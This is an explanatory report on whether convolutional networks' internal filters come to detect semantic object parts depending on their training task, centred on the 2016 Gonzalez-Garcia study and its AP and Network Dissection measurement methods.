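# Whether neural networks learn object-part representations depending on the task they are trained for

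## Object parts, training tasks and the proposed link between them

An image-recognition network learns from photographs and labels such as "bicycle" or "cat". The labels don't identify parts such as wheels or ears, but some of the pattern detectors inside a trained network respond mainly to wheels, heads or legs. Researchers call this the emergence of semantic parts, which are regions of an object that people have names for.

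In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) proposed that the training task determines how far a network learns to represent object parts. They compared three networks of the same design, one trained to detect objects, one to name the main object in a photograph, and one to name the kind of place shown. Part detectors were most common in the detection network and least common in the scene network, and they inferred that a network seems to "learn parts to the degree it needs them". This report calls that idea the task-demand hypothesis. If it is right, knowing only a network's task is enough to predict something about its internal representations. The hypothesis goes well beyond the three-network comparison that prompted it.

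### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position, adds up the products and sets any negative result to zero. This produces a grid of numbers called the filter's feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Some layers then shrink the maps by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Filters in the next layer take these maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. For example, filters in one layer might respond to curved edges, and filters a few layers later to something like a rim with spokes.

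Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used AlexNet for all three networks, a design that won the ImageNet classification challenge in 2012 and is very small by current standards. It has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

A filter's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect one of its responses, and it grows with depth. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, calculated that in this architecture it is 19 pixels across after the first layer and 195 pixels across, most of the input image, after the fifth. They also measured how much of that region matters in practice by moving a small random patch over each image in about 5,000 positions and recording how the filter's response changed. For the fifth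 layer, the effective region was only about 70 pixels across, or a third of the image's width. In a photograph that one object fills, that is roughly the size of a head or a wheel, so a filter in this layer could plausibly detect a part.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. The last layer outputs a probability for every class, and training compares these probabilities with the correct label through a loss function, usually the cross-entropy:

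loss = −log(probability given to the correct class)

The loss is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The backpropagation algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This process repeats over millions of images. The loss formula doesn't refer to object parts, so a filter can come to respond to wheels only because that response lowered the loss, or as a by-product of something else that did. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that such networks, unlike many earlier recognition systems, have no explicit mechanism for matching an eye in one photograph with an eye in another.

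### The three tasks

Take a photograph of a bedroom in which a bicycle leans against the wall beside a potted plant.

In image classification, a network names the main object in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) defines the standard version, in which each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000 object categories and the network outputs a category but no location. The classification network learned from about 1.3 million such photographs. If the annotators had labelled our example photograph "bicycle", that would be the only correct answer, even though the photograph also shows a plant.

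In object detection, a network must draw a labelled box around every instance of every class on a list. When the 2016 study appeared, the usual test was PASCAL VOC, a yearly benchmark that began in 2005 (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2010, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*). Its 2012 edition had 20 classes and 21,738 images. The classes include bicycles and potted plants but not beds, so the correct output here is two labelled boxes.

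R-CNN, the detection system behind the 2016 comparison, makes detection much closer to classification. As *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) explains, a separate program first proposes regions that might contain an object. The system adds a 16-pixel margin around each region, warps the result to a fixed size and feeds it to the network. The network therefore supplies features for classifying each box as one of the 20 classes or as background. Because PASCAL VOC is small for training a network of this size, the detection network first learned ImageNet classification, then continued training from those weights on the boxes.

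Scene classification means identifying the kind of place the photograph shows. The scene network was trained on a version of the Places database with 205 categories and about 2.5 million images. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) traces the category list to words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place". Scene labels can differ subtly from object labels. An "elevator" in ImageNet is an object, whereas in Places the word covers an elevator door, interior or lobby, depending on where the observer stands. The correct scene label for our photograph is "bedroom", regardless of the bicycle.

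A wheel is good evidence that the object is a bicycle, since it rules out most of the 1,000 categories, but a network trained to name the object might get by on its outline, its texture or the surroundings. Detection gives the network some extra encouragement to learn parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues argue that the boxes put every object at a similar size, with its parts in fairly stable positions, and that this makes parts easier to learn. Detection might also reward some sense of how the parts fit together, because a box that holds only one wheel is a poor detection of a bicycle. But the detector only has to tell a bicycle from 19 other classes, most of them as unlike it as a cat or a bottle, which ought to take less detail than picking it out of 1,000.

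The scene network seems to recognize bedrooms mainly by whole objects. Zhou and colleagues took bedroom photographs in which people had outlined every object, and removed objects one at a time for as long as the network still classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Patches of background can also help identify a scene, such as water and sky for a beach. Object parts may still be useful for the scene task, because a headboard or a pillow could help the network detect the bed.

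For reasons like these, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues expected fewer part detectors in the classification network than in the detection network, and fewer still in the scene network. They based this order on how much each task should need parts, but they did not measure that need, and one could argue for a different order based on the size of the class list.

Zhou and colleagues had raised a further complication two years earlier. We think of a face as made of eyes, a nose and a mouth because we have words for those things. Other regions may be more useful for recognition, and an algorithm could divide an object in any of several ways and do about equally well with each. A task may therefore reward knowledge of local pieces without rewarding knowledge of named ones. For example, a filter that detects the lower rim of a wheel together with a strip of road would be useful, but that combination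 would not count as a semantic part.

### From striking pictures to counting

The belief that networks contain part detectors began with visualizations of their features. Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a single strong response back to the pixels that caused it. They kept one value in a layer, set all the others to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to the image. For each of a random selection of feature maps, they displayed the nine strongest responses from a large set of photographs. One fourth-layer map showed dog faces and another showed birds' legs. Fifth-layer maps showed entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs.

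They also ran a small test of whether the network responds to the same part similarly in different images. In five frontal photographs of dogs, they masked the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random region, and compared how each mask changed the network's features across the dogs. A lower score means a more consistent change. In the fifth layer, the eyes scored 0.067 and 0.069 and the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random regions. By the seventh layer, the difference had nearly disappeared. The fifth-layer result is decent evidence that the network matches parts across images to some extent, though it comes from only five dogs.

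Later authors often cite *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) for the same belief, though its connection to that belief is less direct. Their method uses the score for a whole class, either to generate an image that raises the score or to map the pixels of a given photograph to which the score is most sensitive. They remarked that such a map might pick out only the most discriminative part of an object, but they did not examine what individual filters in the middle of the network respond to.

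A display of a filter's strongest responses hides all the others. Suppose a filter's nine highest values all fall on wheels, and its next thousand fall on clocks, plates and the edges of tables. The display makes it look like a wheel detector, and also leaves out every wheel to which the filter did not respond. Only a count of misses and false alarms over a whole set of images can distinguish this filter from a real wheel detector. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had people judge filters of the detection network by their ten strongest responses per object class, 59 of 105 annotated parts appeared to have a matching filter. When they scored detections over all the images, 34 did, even when several filters could be combined to detect a part.

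### What the hypothesis claims

"Learn parts to the degree it needs them" packs together three claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

- The amount claim: networks trained for different tasks differ in how much they encode about parts. To test it, one scores several networks with the same measure on the same annotated parts.
- The cause claim: they differ because parts are more useful for some tasks than for others. To test it, one has to change the task and hold the training images, the starting weights and the architecture fixed.
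- The selection claim: the particular parts that a network learns are the ones that help it. To test it, one needs a measure of usefulness for each part, obtained separately from the measure of how well the network detects that part.

The 2016 comparison of tasks bears directly on the amount claim but is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the scene network differed from the other two in its photographs as well as its task. ImageNet pictures tend to centre on one object, while Places pictures show many objects in a wide view, so a bicycle wheel that is a hundred pixels across in ImageNet may be ten pixels across in Places. If the scene network learned few parts for that reason alone, the amount claim would be true and the cause claim false. The detection network started with weights from a network trained for classification, so some of its part detectors may have come from that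 earlier training.

The selection claim is independent of the others. It concerns differences between parts, so one network is enough to test it, and it could hold in every network even if all tasks produced the same amount of part coding.

### Information present and information used

A network may contain information about a part without relying on it. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the features of a frozen network. If a probe can tell from the features where the wheel is, the features contain that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a successful probe does not show that the model depends on what the probe found. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

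*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws a finer distinction between information that is relevant to a task, information in a format that later stages could easily read, and information that has a causal effect on what the system does. None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, a simple linear probe can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of a convolutional network trained only to name categories, although ignoring pose would seem to help with naming. Similarly, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and that much of this came from the pre-trained word representations the models started with. If vision networks behave in the same way, a high part score is weak evidence that the task needed the part.

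Vision transformers are a newer network design in which every region of the image can exchange information with every other. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers that used a vision transformer's features at one location, a bird's head or wing, to predict attributes of either part. With DINOv3, a model trained without human labels, features from the wrong part did almost as well as features from the right one. Being able to predict "black bill" from features at the head therefore does not show that the model stores information about the bill there, or separately from the rest of the bird.

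To find out whether a network uses something, one has to interfere with it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this in two ways. They silenced a filter by setting its feature map to zero, and they blacked out a part in the image. In both cases they averaged the fall in the score for the correct class over all the images concerned:

δ = average of (score before − score after)

A large δ means that the filter or part is discriminative. Blacking out the wheels shows that the network relies on that region of the image, but not which filters carry the information. Silencing a filter shows that the network relies on that filter, but the filter may respond to something other than a named part.

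What a filter responds to does not always indicate how much it matters to the network's output. In one photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the network's confidence in the right answer fell most when they covered a wheel. Larger studies of silenced units have produced mixed results. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) compares two of them. In one, a unit's selectivity for a class did not predict its contribution to performance, and in the other a handful of units accounted for most of the accuracy on particular classes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, although some interpretable units do have a function.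 They also note from work on language models that when researchers remove one component, later ones can partly make up for the loss. A small δ therefore does not prove that a filter was unused.

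## How filters are tested as part detectors

To find out how many parts a network had learned, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treated every filter as a possible part detector. They turned each peak in a filter's response into a box on the photograph and compared these boxes with the true positions of wheels, heads and other parts. A filter whose boxes fall on wheels and rarely on anything else gets a high score for wheels.

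The true positions come from PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people outlined the parts of objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a box around each outline. They also simplified the labels, so that front-left and back-left car wheels both became "car wheel", and a person's upper and lower arm became a single arm. This left 105 parts in 16 object classes.

### From a response to a scored box

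Suppose we want to know whether one filter in layer 5 of the detection network detects bicycle wheels. We first crop a photograph to the bicycle's annotated box, using the same margin and warping as in the network's training.

For this crop, the filter produces a feature map, which in layer 5 is a 13 by 13 grid of responses. Every local maximum of the map, a position where the response is higher than at the neighbouring positions, becomes one detection. In his doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection*, Gonzalez-Garcia (2017) counts even faint peaks and uses the height of each peak as the detection's score. If our filter peaks strongly on both wheels and faintly on the saddle, it yields three detections, with the saddle ranked last.

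Each detection begins as the receptive field of its peak, which is always a square. In layer 5 that square takes in most of the bicycle, so it is a poor outline of a wheel. The usual measure of fit between two boxes is their intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A square receptive field twice as wide and tall as the wheel inside it has an IoU of only 0.25 with the wheel's bounding box. A square is also the wrong shape for a leg, and a filter may respond most when the part is off to one side of its receptive field.

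To correct for all this, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained a small regression model (regressor) for every pairing of a filter with a part. With 256 filters and 105 parts, layer 5 alone has 26,880 regressors. The training examples for our filter and the bicycle wheel are all the peaks whose receptive field is centred inside an annotated wheel. For each peak, the regressor takes 11 numbers as input: the horizontal and vertical position of that centre, and the nine responses in the 3 × 3 block of the feature map around the peak. From these it predicts how far to move the centre in each direction, and how wide and tall to make the box.

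Each of the four predictions is a weighted sum of the 11 inputs. The weights are those that minimize a weighted squared error:

w* = argmin_w Σ_k a_k (t_k − w · γ_k)²

Here k runs over the training peaks, γ_k is the list of 11 inputs for peak k, and t_k is the correct value of the quantity being predicted, such as the true width of the wheel. The factor a_k is the height of the peak. It gives an error at a strong response more weight than the same error at a weak one, so the boxes fit best where the filter responds most.

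The argument for this step is that a filter which always responds at the same place relative to a wheel can be used to locate the wheel, even if its receptive field fits the wheel badly. This is reasonable, but the step loosens the meaning of "wheel detector". A filter that responds to the bottom of the tyre and a strip of road can now count as a detector of whole wheels, because the regressor predicts the rest of the box. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did find filters that specialize in the bottom of bicycle wheels.

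When several corrected boxes overlap heavily, the procedure keeps the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. A remaining box counts as a hit if its IoU with an annotated wheel is at least 0.4, and as a false alarm otherwise. This standard is fairly lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways from the wheel by about 43% of its width and still count as a hit.

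The last step turns hits and false alarms into one number, the average precision (AP). The procedure ranks the filter's detections from all bicycle images by score and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are hits, and recall is the share of all annotated wheels found so far. AP is the average precision over the full range of recall. For example, suppose the images contain four wheels and the ranked detections are hit, hit, false alarm, hit, false alarm. Precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed wheel counts as 0. The average is 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

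The best single filter in layer 5 for bicycle wheels reached an AP of 57.1. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) later used a bicycle-wheel filter from this study, unit 246, as its example of a part detector in a network trained on objects.

### Choosing a combination of filters

One filter might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle. Neither would find every wheel, but together they might. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also pooled the detections of several filters and scored the pool as a single detector. They described each possible combination by a list z of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every filter it includes, and looked for the list with the highest AP:

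z* = argmax_z AP(all detections of the filters i for which z_i = 1)

Layer 5 has 256 filters and therefore about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations, far too many to try, so the search used a genetic algorithm, a method modelled loosely on natural selection. The algorithm started with 200 random combinations, which averaged about five filters each in layer 5. In every generation it computed the AP of all 200, favoured the better ones as parents, and produced new combinations by mixing pairs of parents and adding or removing some filters at random. Over 100 generations it evaluated at most about 20,000 combinations for each part and layer, so the best one found may not be the best possible.

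For the bicycle wheel in layer 5, the search selected 16 filters with a joint AP of 63.2, about six points above the best single filter. In layers 2 to 4, it found no combination that improved on the best single filter for this part.

### Results for the detection network

The mean of the AP values over all 105 parts (mAP) rose steadily with depth. Filter combinations scored 9.6 in layer 1, 19.1 in layer 3, 21.1 in layer 4 and 24.2 in layer 5. The average hides enormous differences between parts, as this selection from the results of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues shows:

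| Part | Best filter, layer 1 | Best filter, layer 5 | Combination, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Car door | 5.3 | 16.5 | 24.0 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Bicycle handlebar | 2.8 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Horse eye | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

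The person's head is probably the most convincing entry. A single filter scores almost nothing in layer 1 but 58.2 in layer 5, and adding other filters during the search did not improve the result. No filter or combination of filters in any layer detects the horse's eye.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as learned if the combination in layer 5 reached 30 AP, and 34 of the 105 parts did. They called this threshold generous, though any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. In an earlier version of the study, they divided the same 16 classes into 123 parts and also counted 34 as learned. In that version's full table, 11 of the 34 score between 30 and 40, including bird heads at 30.3 and human hair at 30.6, so a threshold of 40 would have left 23.

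The count is much higher if one ignores false alarms, with the combination finding more than half of all annotated instances for 71 parts. The combination for car doors finds 80% of them, about the same share as the bicycle-wheel combination finds of wheels, but its AP is only 24.0 because so many of its other boxes fall elsewhere on the car. So the network has filters that respond to doors, but they also respond to many other things.

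### What raises the scores

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose conditions that would help part detectors emerge, so low scores are more informative than high ones. If the combination of filters for horse eyes fails even under these conditions, probably no single filter in the layer detects horse eyes well. A high score might be due largely to the favorable conditions.

The regressor made the most visible difference, raising the average for the best single filters in layer 5 from 6.1 mAP with uncorrected receptive fields to 19.0. Without correction, only large parts such as the bodies of bottles and the torsos of cows and birds were detectable. The lower figure understates how well filters respond to parts, since even a perfect ear filter would fail if its box covered the whole cat. But the higher figure partly measures the regressor. One of the regressor's inputs is the position of the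 peak within the crop, and because every crop frames a whole object, position alone gives some information about which part is there and how large it is.

The choice of test images also tends to raise the scores. The detection network learned from a set of photographs that includes all those used to test its filters. The regressors learned from annotated parts in the same training set, and the genetic algorithm chose filter combinations by the same AP that the study reports. A search over thousands of combinations will find some that do well partly by luck, so some of the gain from 19.0 for single filters to 24.2 for combinations would probably disappear on new photographs, though we can't tell how much from the reported scores.

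Testing filters only inside the object's box prevents many false alarms. For bicycle wheels, the test uses only crops of bicycles, where nearly everything round is a wheel. A filter that responds to any circle would also respond to clocks and plates, but these rarely appear in the crops and so hardly affect its AP. A score of 63.2 therefore shows that the filters can tell wheels from frames, saddles and handlebars, but not that they could find wheels in a photograph of a cluttered room.

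Large parts benefit from the box even more directly. If a detection covers the whole object, its IoU with a part equals the fraction of the object's box that the part's box fills, so it counts as a hit for any part that fills at least 40%. The body of a bottle takes up most of the bottle, which is presumably why one filter in layer 1 scores 73.0 for it. Filters in that layer respond to edges and patches of colour a few pixels across, so none of them can represent the body of a bottle. However, the regressor can draw the right box from any filter that responds near the middle of the crop.

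The bottle is one of ten such cases among the 34 passing parts in the full table of the 123-part version. A single layer-1 filter already exceeds 30 AP for bottle bodies, the foliage of potted plants, television screens, the fronts of trains, and the torsos of horses, sheep, cows, cats, birds and dogs. Passing the threshold of 30 is therefore not evidence that the network learned these parts. Most of them score much higher in layer 5, where the sheep's torso rises from 43.6 to 85.4, so the deeper filters contribute something.

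Over all parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between the average size of a part and its AP, so size accounts for about half of the variation in AP. The pattern is easy to see in wheels because they are much the same on every vehicle. The combinations in layer 5 score 63.7 for motorbike wheels and 63.2 for bicycle wheels, which are large compared with the vehicle, but 39.4 for car wheels, 22.7 for bus wheels and 1.4 for aeroplane wheels.

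This correlation may arise because large parts are easier for a filter to hit, whatever it responds to. Networks may also learn large parts more readily, perhaps because these parts suit the receptive fields or help more with recognition. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, but we can't tell from the correlation how much each contributes. Size is not the only factor, since a standing person's head is small but scores 58.2, while the legs score only 10.7.

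### The missing score for an untrained network

If an edge filter can score an AP of 73.0 for a bottle's body, an AP has little meaning until we know what the same procedure would give a network of the same design with random weights. That network's filters also produce feature maps with peaks, so one could train regressors on those peaks, run the genetic algorithm and compute an mAP. Only the part of a trained network's mAP above the random network's would be evidence of learning.

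The floor matters especially when comparing networks, because it changes the relative size of the difference between them, though not their order. For example, the scene network scores 18.1 in layer 5 and the detection network scores 24.2. If the floor is zero, the scene network has learned roughly 25% less about parts by this measure. If the floor is 10, it has learned 43% less.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did not include an untrained network, and nobody seems to have published a score for one on PASCAL-Part since. The closest thing to an untrained baseline in their results is layer 1's score of 9.6 mAP. It is an imperfect substitute because layer 1's edge and colour filters were also learned in training, and because random filters in layer 5 would have much larger receptive fields than those in layer 1.

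Work on whole objects suggests that even untrained networks could score well on tests for part detectors. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) summed the final feature maps of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with random weights and drew a box around the region where the sum was above average. The box matched the annotated object, with an IoU of at least 0.5, in 48.2% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 51.9% for a fully trained ResNet-50. On a dataset of bird photographs, the figures were 41.8% with random weights and 44.8% with full training.

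Cao and Wu suggest that this happens because backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and smooth regions are more likely to become zero after many layers that set negative values to zero. In support of this, localization on ImageNet fell to 36.6% when they replaced that operation with a smooth function, and to 41.3% when they kept only the first stage of the network. Some of the success comes from photographs in which one object fills most of the frame. If random filters respond more to texture, they might respond more to a spoked wheel than to the empty space inside a bicycle frame, and a random network could then get some AP for wheels. However, Cao and Wu pooled all the feature maps and looked for whole objects, so they did not measure how well single filters detect parts.

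A different measure suggests that networks start with almost no part detectors. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tracked an AlexNet as it learned to classify scenes. Their method, Network Dissection, compares the strongest 0.5% of a filter's responses with pixel-level outlines of many concepts and labels the filter a detector if the overlap (IoU) exceeds 0.04. Part and object detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps (roughly 2.6 million images), and the network had essentially none before then. The earlier paper by Bau and colleagues also lists a random AlexNet among the networks tested, but its discussion of the results never mentions that network.

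This near-zero floor does not apply to the AP scores. The AP test uses a regressor, crops to the object and searches for combinations, and Network Dissection does none of these. Each step could raise an untrained network's score. The floor for AP is therefore probably above zero and varies by part, from high for torsos and bottle bodies to close to zero for ears and eyes.

### What people see in the strongest responses

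AP can only be used to score filters on parts that are labeled in PASCAL-Part. The dataset has no label for car door handles, for instance, so a filter that detected them perfectly would get no credit for it. For this reason, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran a second test in which people judged the filters by eye.

One study paired each of the 256 filters in layer 5 of a detection network with each of 16 object classes, giving 4,096 combinations. For each combination, annotators saw the ten images of that class in which the filter responded most strongly, with the responding regions highlighted. They said whether the regions consistently covered the same thing and, if so, named it. Agreement between annotators was 79%.

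On average, 7% of the detection network's layer-5 filters, or about 18 of 256, responded consistently to a semantic part of a given class. Another 13% responded to something else, such as a piece of a part or a patch of background. People found no common theme for the remaining 80%. Few filters therefore responded to the nameable parts of any one class, even when judged only by their best examples.

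The results look more favorable when counted by part instead of by filter. The annotators found a matching filter for 59 of the annotated parts, including nearly all of the 34 that pass by AP. It is unclear why about 25 other parts seem to be present in the top images but score badly over all images.

A filter's strongest responses don't show how often it misses the part it seems to detect. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one unit in the first fully connected layer, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But these were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images that the network classified correctly, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 of the 1,241. Even with the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, more than 99%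 of the images above it showed something else. This unit was tested on a whole object class and is not a convolutional filter, but a filter for cat ears could behave in the same way.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) pointed out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that such tests also cannot detect a label that is too broad. In their example, a unit that responds only to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat produce the three strongest responses. Both "pet" and "animal" describe these three images, so a test that uses only them gives both labels a perfect score. IoU over all six images gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5.

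They then tested 18 measures by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones to see whether the score would fall. Scoring only the strongest responses failed this test, while IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is essentially AP, passed. They regard passing as a minimum requirement, so AP could still be flawed, but the result makes 34 a more trustworthy count of reliable detectors than 59.

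Zhou and colleagues found a similar case with Network Dissection. When they mixed a scene network's filters at random, one mixture looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single filter's.

The box requirement probably also explains some of the gap. Annotators could accept a highlighted region on a cat's nose even if it didn't match the nose's outline. To count towards AP, the corrected box had to reach an IoU of 0.4. This is hard for small parts, because an error of a few pixels is enough to cause a miss. Some parts that passed only the human test may therefore have filters that respond to them quite reliably but locate them badly.

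## Whether parts are held by single filters or by groups of filters

In layer 5 of the detection network, a single filter detected people's heads as well as any combination that the search found, but the best score for bicycle wheels required 16 filters. Some parts may therefore have their own filter, while others are represented only by a combination of filters. A comparison of tasks that examines one filter at a time could miss parts that a network represents well.

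### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to examine filters, which they call units, one by one and to match each with a labelled concept.

The concepts come from Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues assembled from existing annotated datasets. Its 1,197 labels include 234 object parts, 584 objects, 468 scenes and smaller sets of textures, materials and colours. Bau and colleagues merged labels for the same English word, so a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in PASCAL-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A unit that responds only to cats' legs therefore misses most of the pixels labelled "leg".

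The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold T that only the strongest 0.5% of the unit's responses exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotations and keep the area where its value exceeds T. This area is the unit's mask for that image.
4. Compute the IoU between the masks and the outlines of each concept, adding up pixels over the whole dataset. For a part, the totals include only images in which some part has a label.
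5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The score for a layer is the number of different labels its units receive, so three wheel units add only one to the count.

As an invented example, suppose a unit's masks cover 10 million pixels and wheels cover 6 million pixels in the same images, with 1 million pixels in both. The IoU for "wheel" is 1 / (10 + 6 − 1), or 0.067. Headlights cover 1 million pixels and share 0.2 million with the masks, so their IoU is 0.2 / (10 + 1 − 0.2), or 0.019. Cars cover 50 million and share 3 million, so their IoU is 3 / (10 + 50 − 3), or 0.053. "Wheel" and "car" both exceed the 0.04 threshold, but the unit counts as a wheel detector because "wheel" scores higher.

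Only 10% of the area in this unit's masks lies on wheels, and the masks cover only 17% of the wheels. The standard is clearly low, partly because a 13 by 13 grid of responses cannot trace an outline closely. Still, the labels make sense to people more often than one might expect from these figures. In an extended version of the study, Zhou and colleagues showed raters the images that most strongly activated each unit of a scene network. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for the layer-5 units that people had described as part detectors, compared with 88% of the labels that people had written. However, there were only 16 such units, and the raters saw only their strongest responses.

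Fixing the share of responses at 0.5% also puts small parts at a disadvantage. If a part's total area is less than 4% of the area of the unit's masks, their IoU cannot reach 0.04 even if the masks include every instance of the part. Some units that respond reliably to eyes, for example, might fall below 0.04 for this reason alone.

Network Dissection differs from the AP test in almost every respect:

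| | AP test | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Crops around an object of known class | Whole images |
| Part labels | 105, separate for each class | 234, shared between classes |
| Responses counted | Every local peak | The strongest 0.5% |
| Help with location | A regressor for each filter and part | None |
| Combinations of filters | Yes | No |
| Standard for a match | IoU of at least 0.4 for each box | IoU above 0.04 over the whole dataset |

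The two IoU thresholds aren't directly comparable, since one applies to a fitted box around a single part and the other to pixels pooled over thousands of images. But a unit can count as a detector in Network Dissection even if most of its strongest responses fall outside the part, which would make its AP low. The choice of 0.04 seems to matter less when comparing networks, since Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the order of the networks stable.

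### Mixing the filters of a layer

At each position in the image, layer 5 of AlexNet produces 256 numbers, one per filter, which can be treated as a point in a space with 256 axes. Network Dissection tests only the axes, which are the individual filters. Bau and colleagues asked whether training lines concepts up with these axes, or whether most directions in the space correspond to some nameable concept, in which case a random mixture of filters would match concepts as often as a single filter does.

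To test whether single filters match concepts better than mixtures of filters do, researchers multiplied the 256 filter responses of a scene network by a random rotation matrix, making each new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones. Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct detectors among the new units. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on a newer set of scene photographs, and both lost many of their detectors. Single filters therefore match nameable concepts far better than random mixtures do.

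The rotation destroys no information, though. Multiplying by the transpose of Q restores the original responses exactly:

r = Qx, and x = Qᵀr

Here x is the original list of responses and r is the rotated one. The next layer can build this correction into its own weights, so a network with rotated features can compute everything the original could.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that training can find such weights. They took an AlexNet trained on the newer scene photographs, froze everything up to layer 5, and retrained the fully connected layers from random weights. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated features and 51.9% with the original ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining.

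Ordinary changes to a network can have a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues trained a scene network with batch normalization, which rescales each filter's responses during training, the number of detectors fell considerably, but accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% without it. They suspect that the rescaling helps the network rotate its axes as it learns. In another experiment, they removed the fully connected layers and tripled the number of filters in layer 5. Many more distinct detectors appeared, but accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point.

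The number of part units can therefore change a lot while the information in the layer stays the same. Suppose network A has 20 distinct part detectors and network B has 10. B may contain less information about parts, or it may spread the same information over more filters, and we can't determine which from the count. If networks trained for different tasks have different counts, they may differ only in how this information is distributed across filters.

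The AP test has the same weakness, even when it combines filters. The genetic algorithm pools the detections of several filters, but it cannot subtract one filter's response from another's, which is generally necessary to undo a rotation. A rotated network would therefore probably get lower AP scores despite containing the same information.

All three networks in the 2016 comparison had the same architecture, so there is no obvious reason why one would spread its parts over more filters than another. But the scores alone don't rule out this possibility.

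### Reading a part from several filters

The rotation test compares single filters with random mixtures of filters, and a well-chosen mixture might still do better than either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for such mixtures by clustering. They ran VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network trained on ImageNet classification, on cropped photographs of six kinds of vehicle. At sampled positions, they recorded the responses of all the filters in a layer as a list and scaled each list to the same overall magnitude. They then grouped lists with similar patterns into clusters, which they called visual concepts.

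A cluster can serve as a part detector, which scores a position higher the closer the responses there are to the cluster's centre. Wang and colleagues also had people annotate the vehicles densely with parts. For all six vehicles, the best cluster for each part had a higher mean AP than the best single filter, with 53 against 36 for cars, 39 against 23 for trains and 83 against 75 for bicycles. Some individual parts were exceptions. In a separate test on annotated points, a single filter scored 41 for the nose of an aeroplane and the best cluster scored 21.

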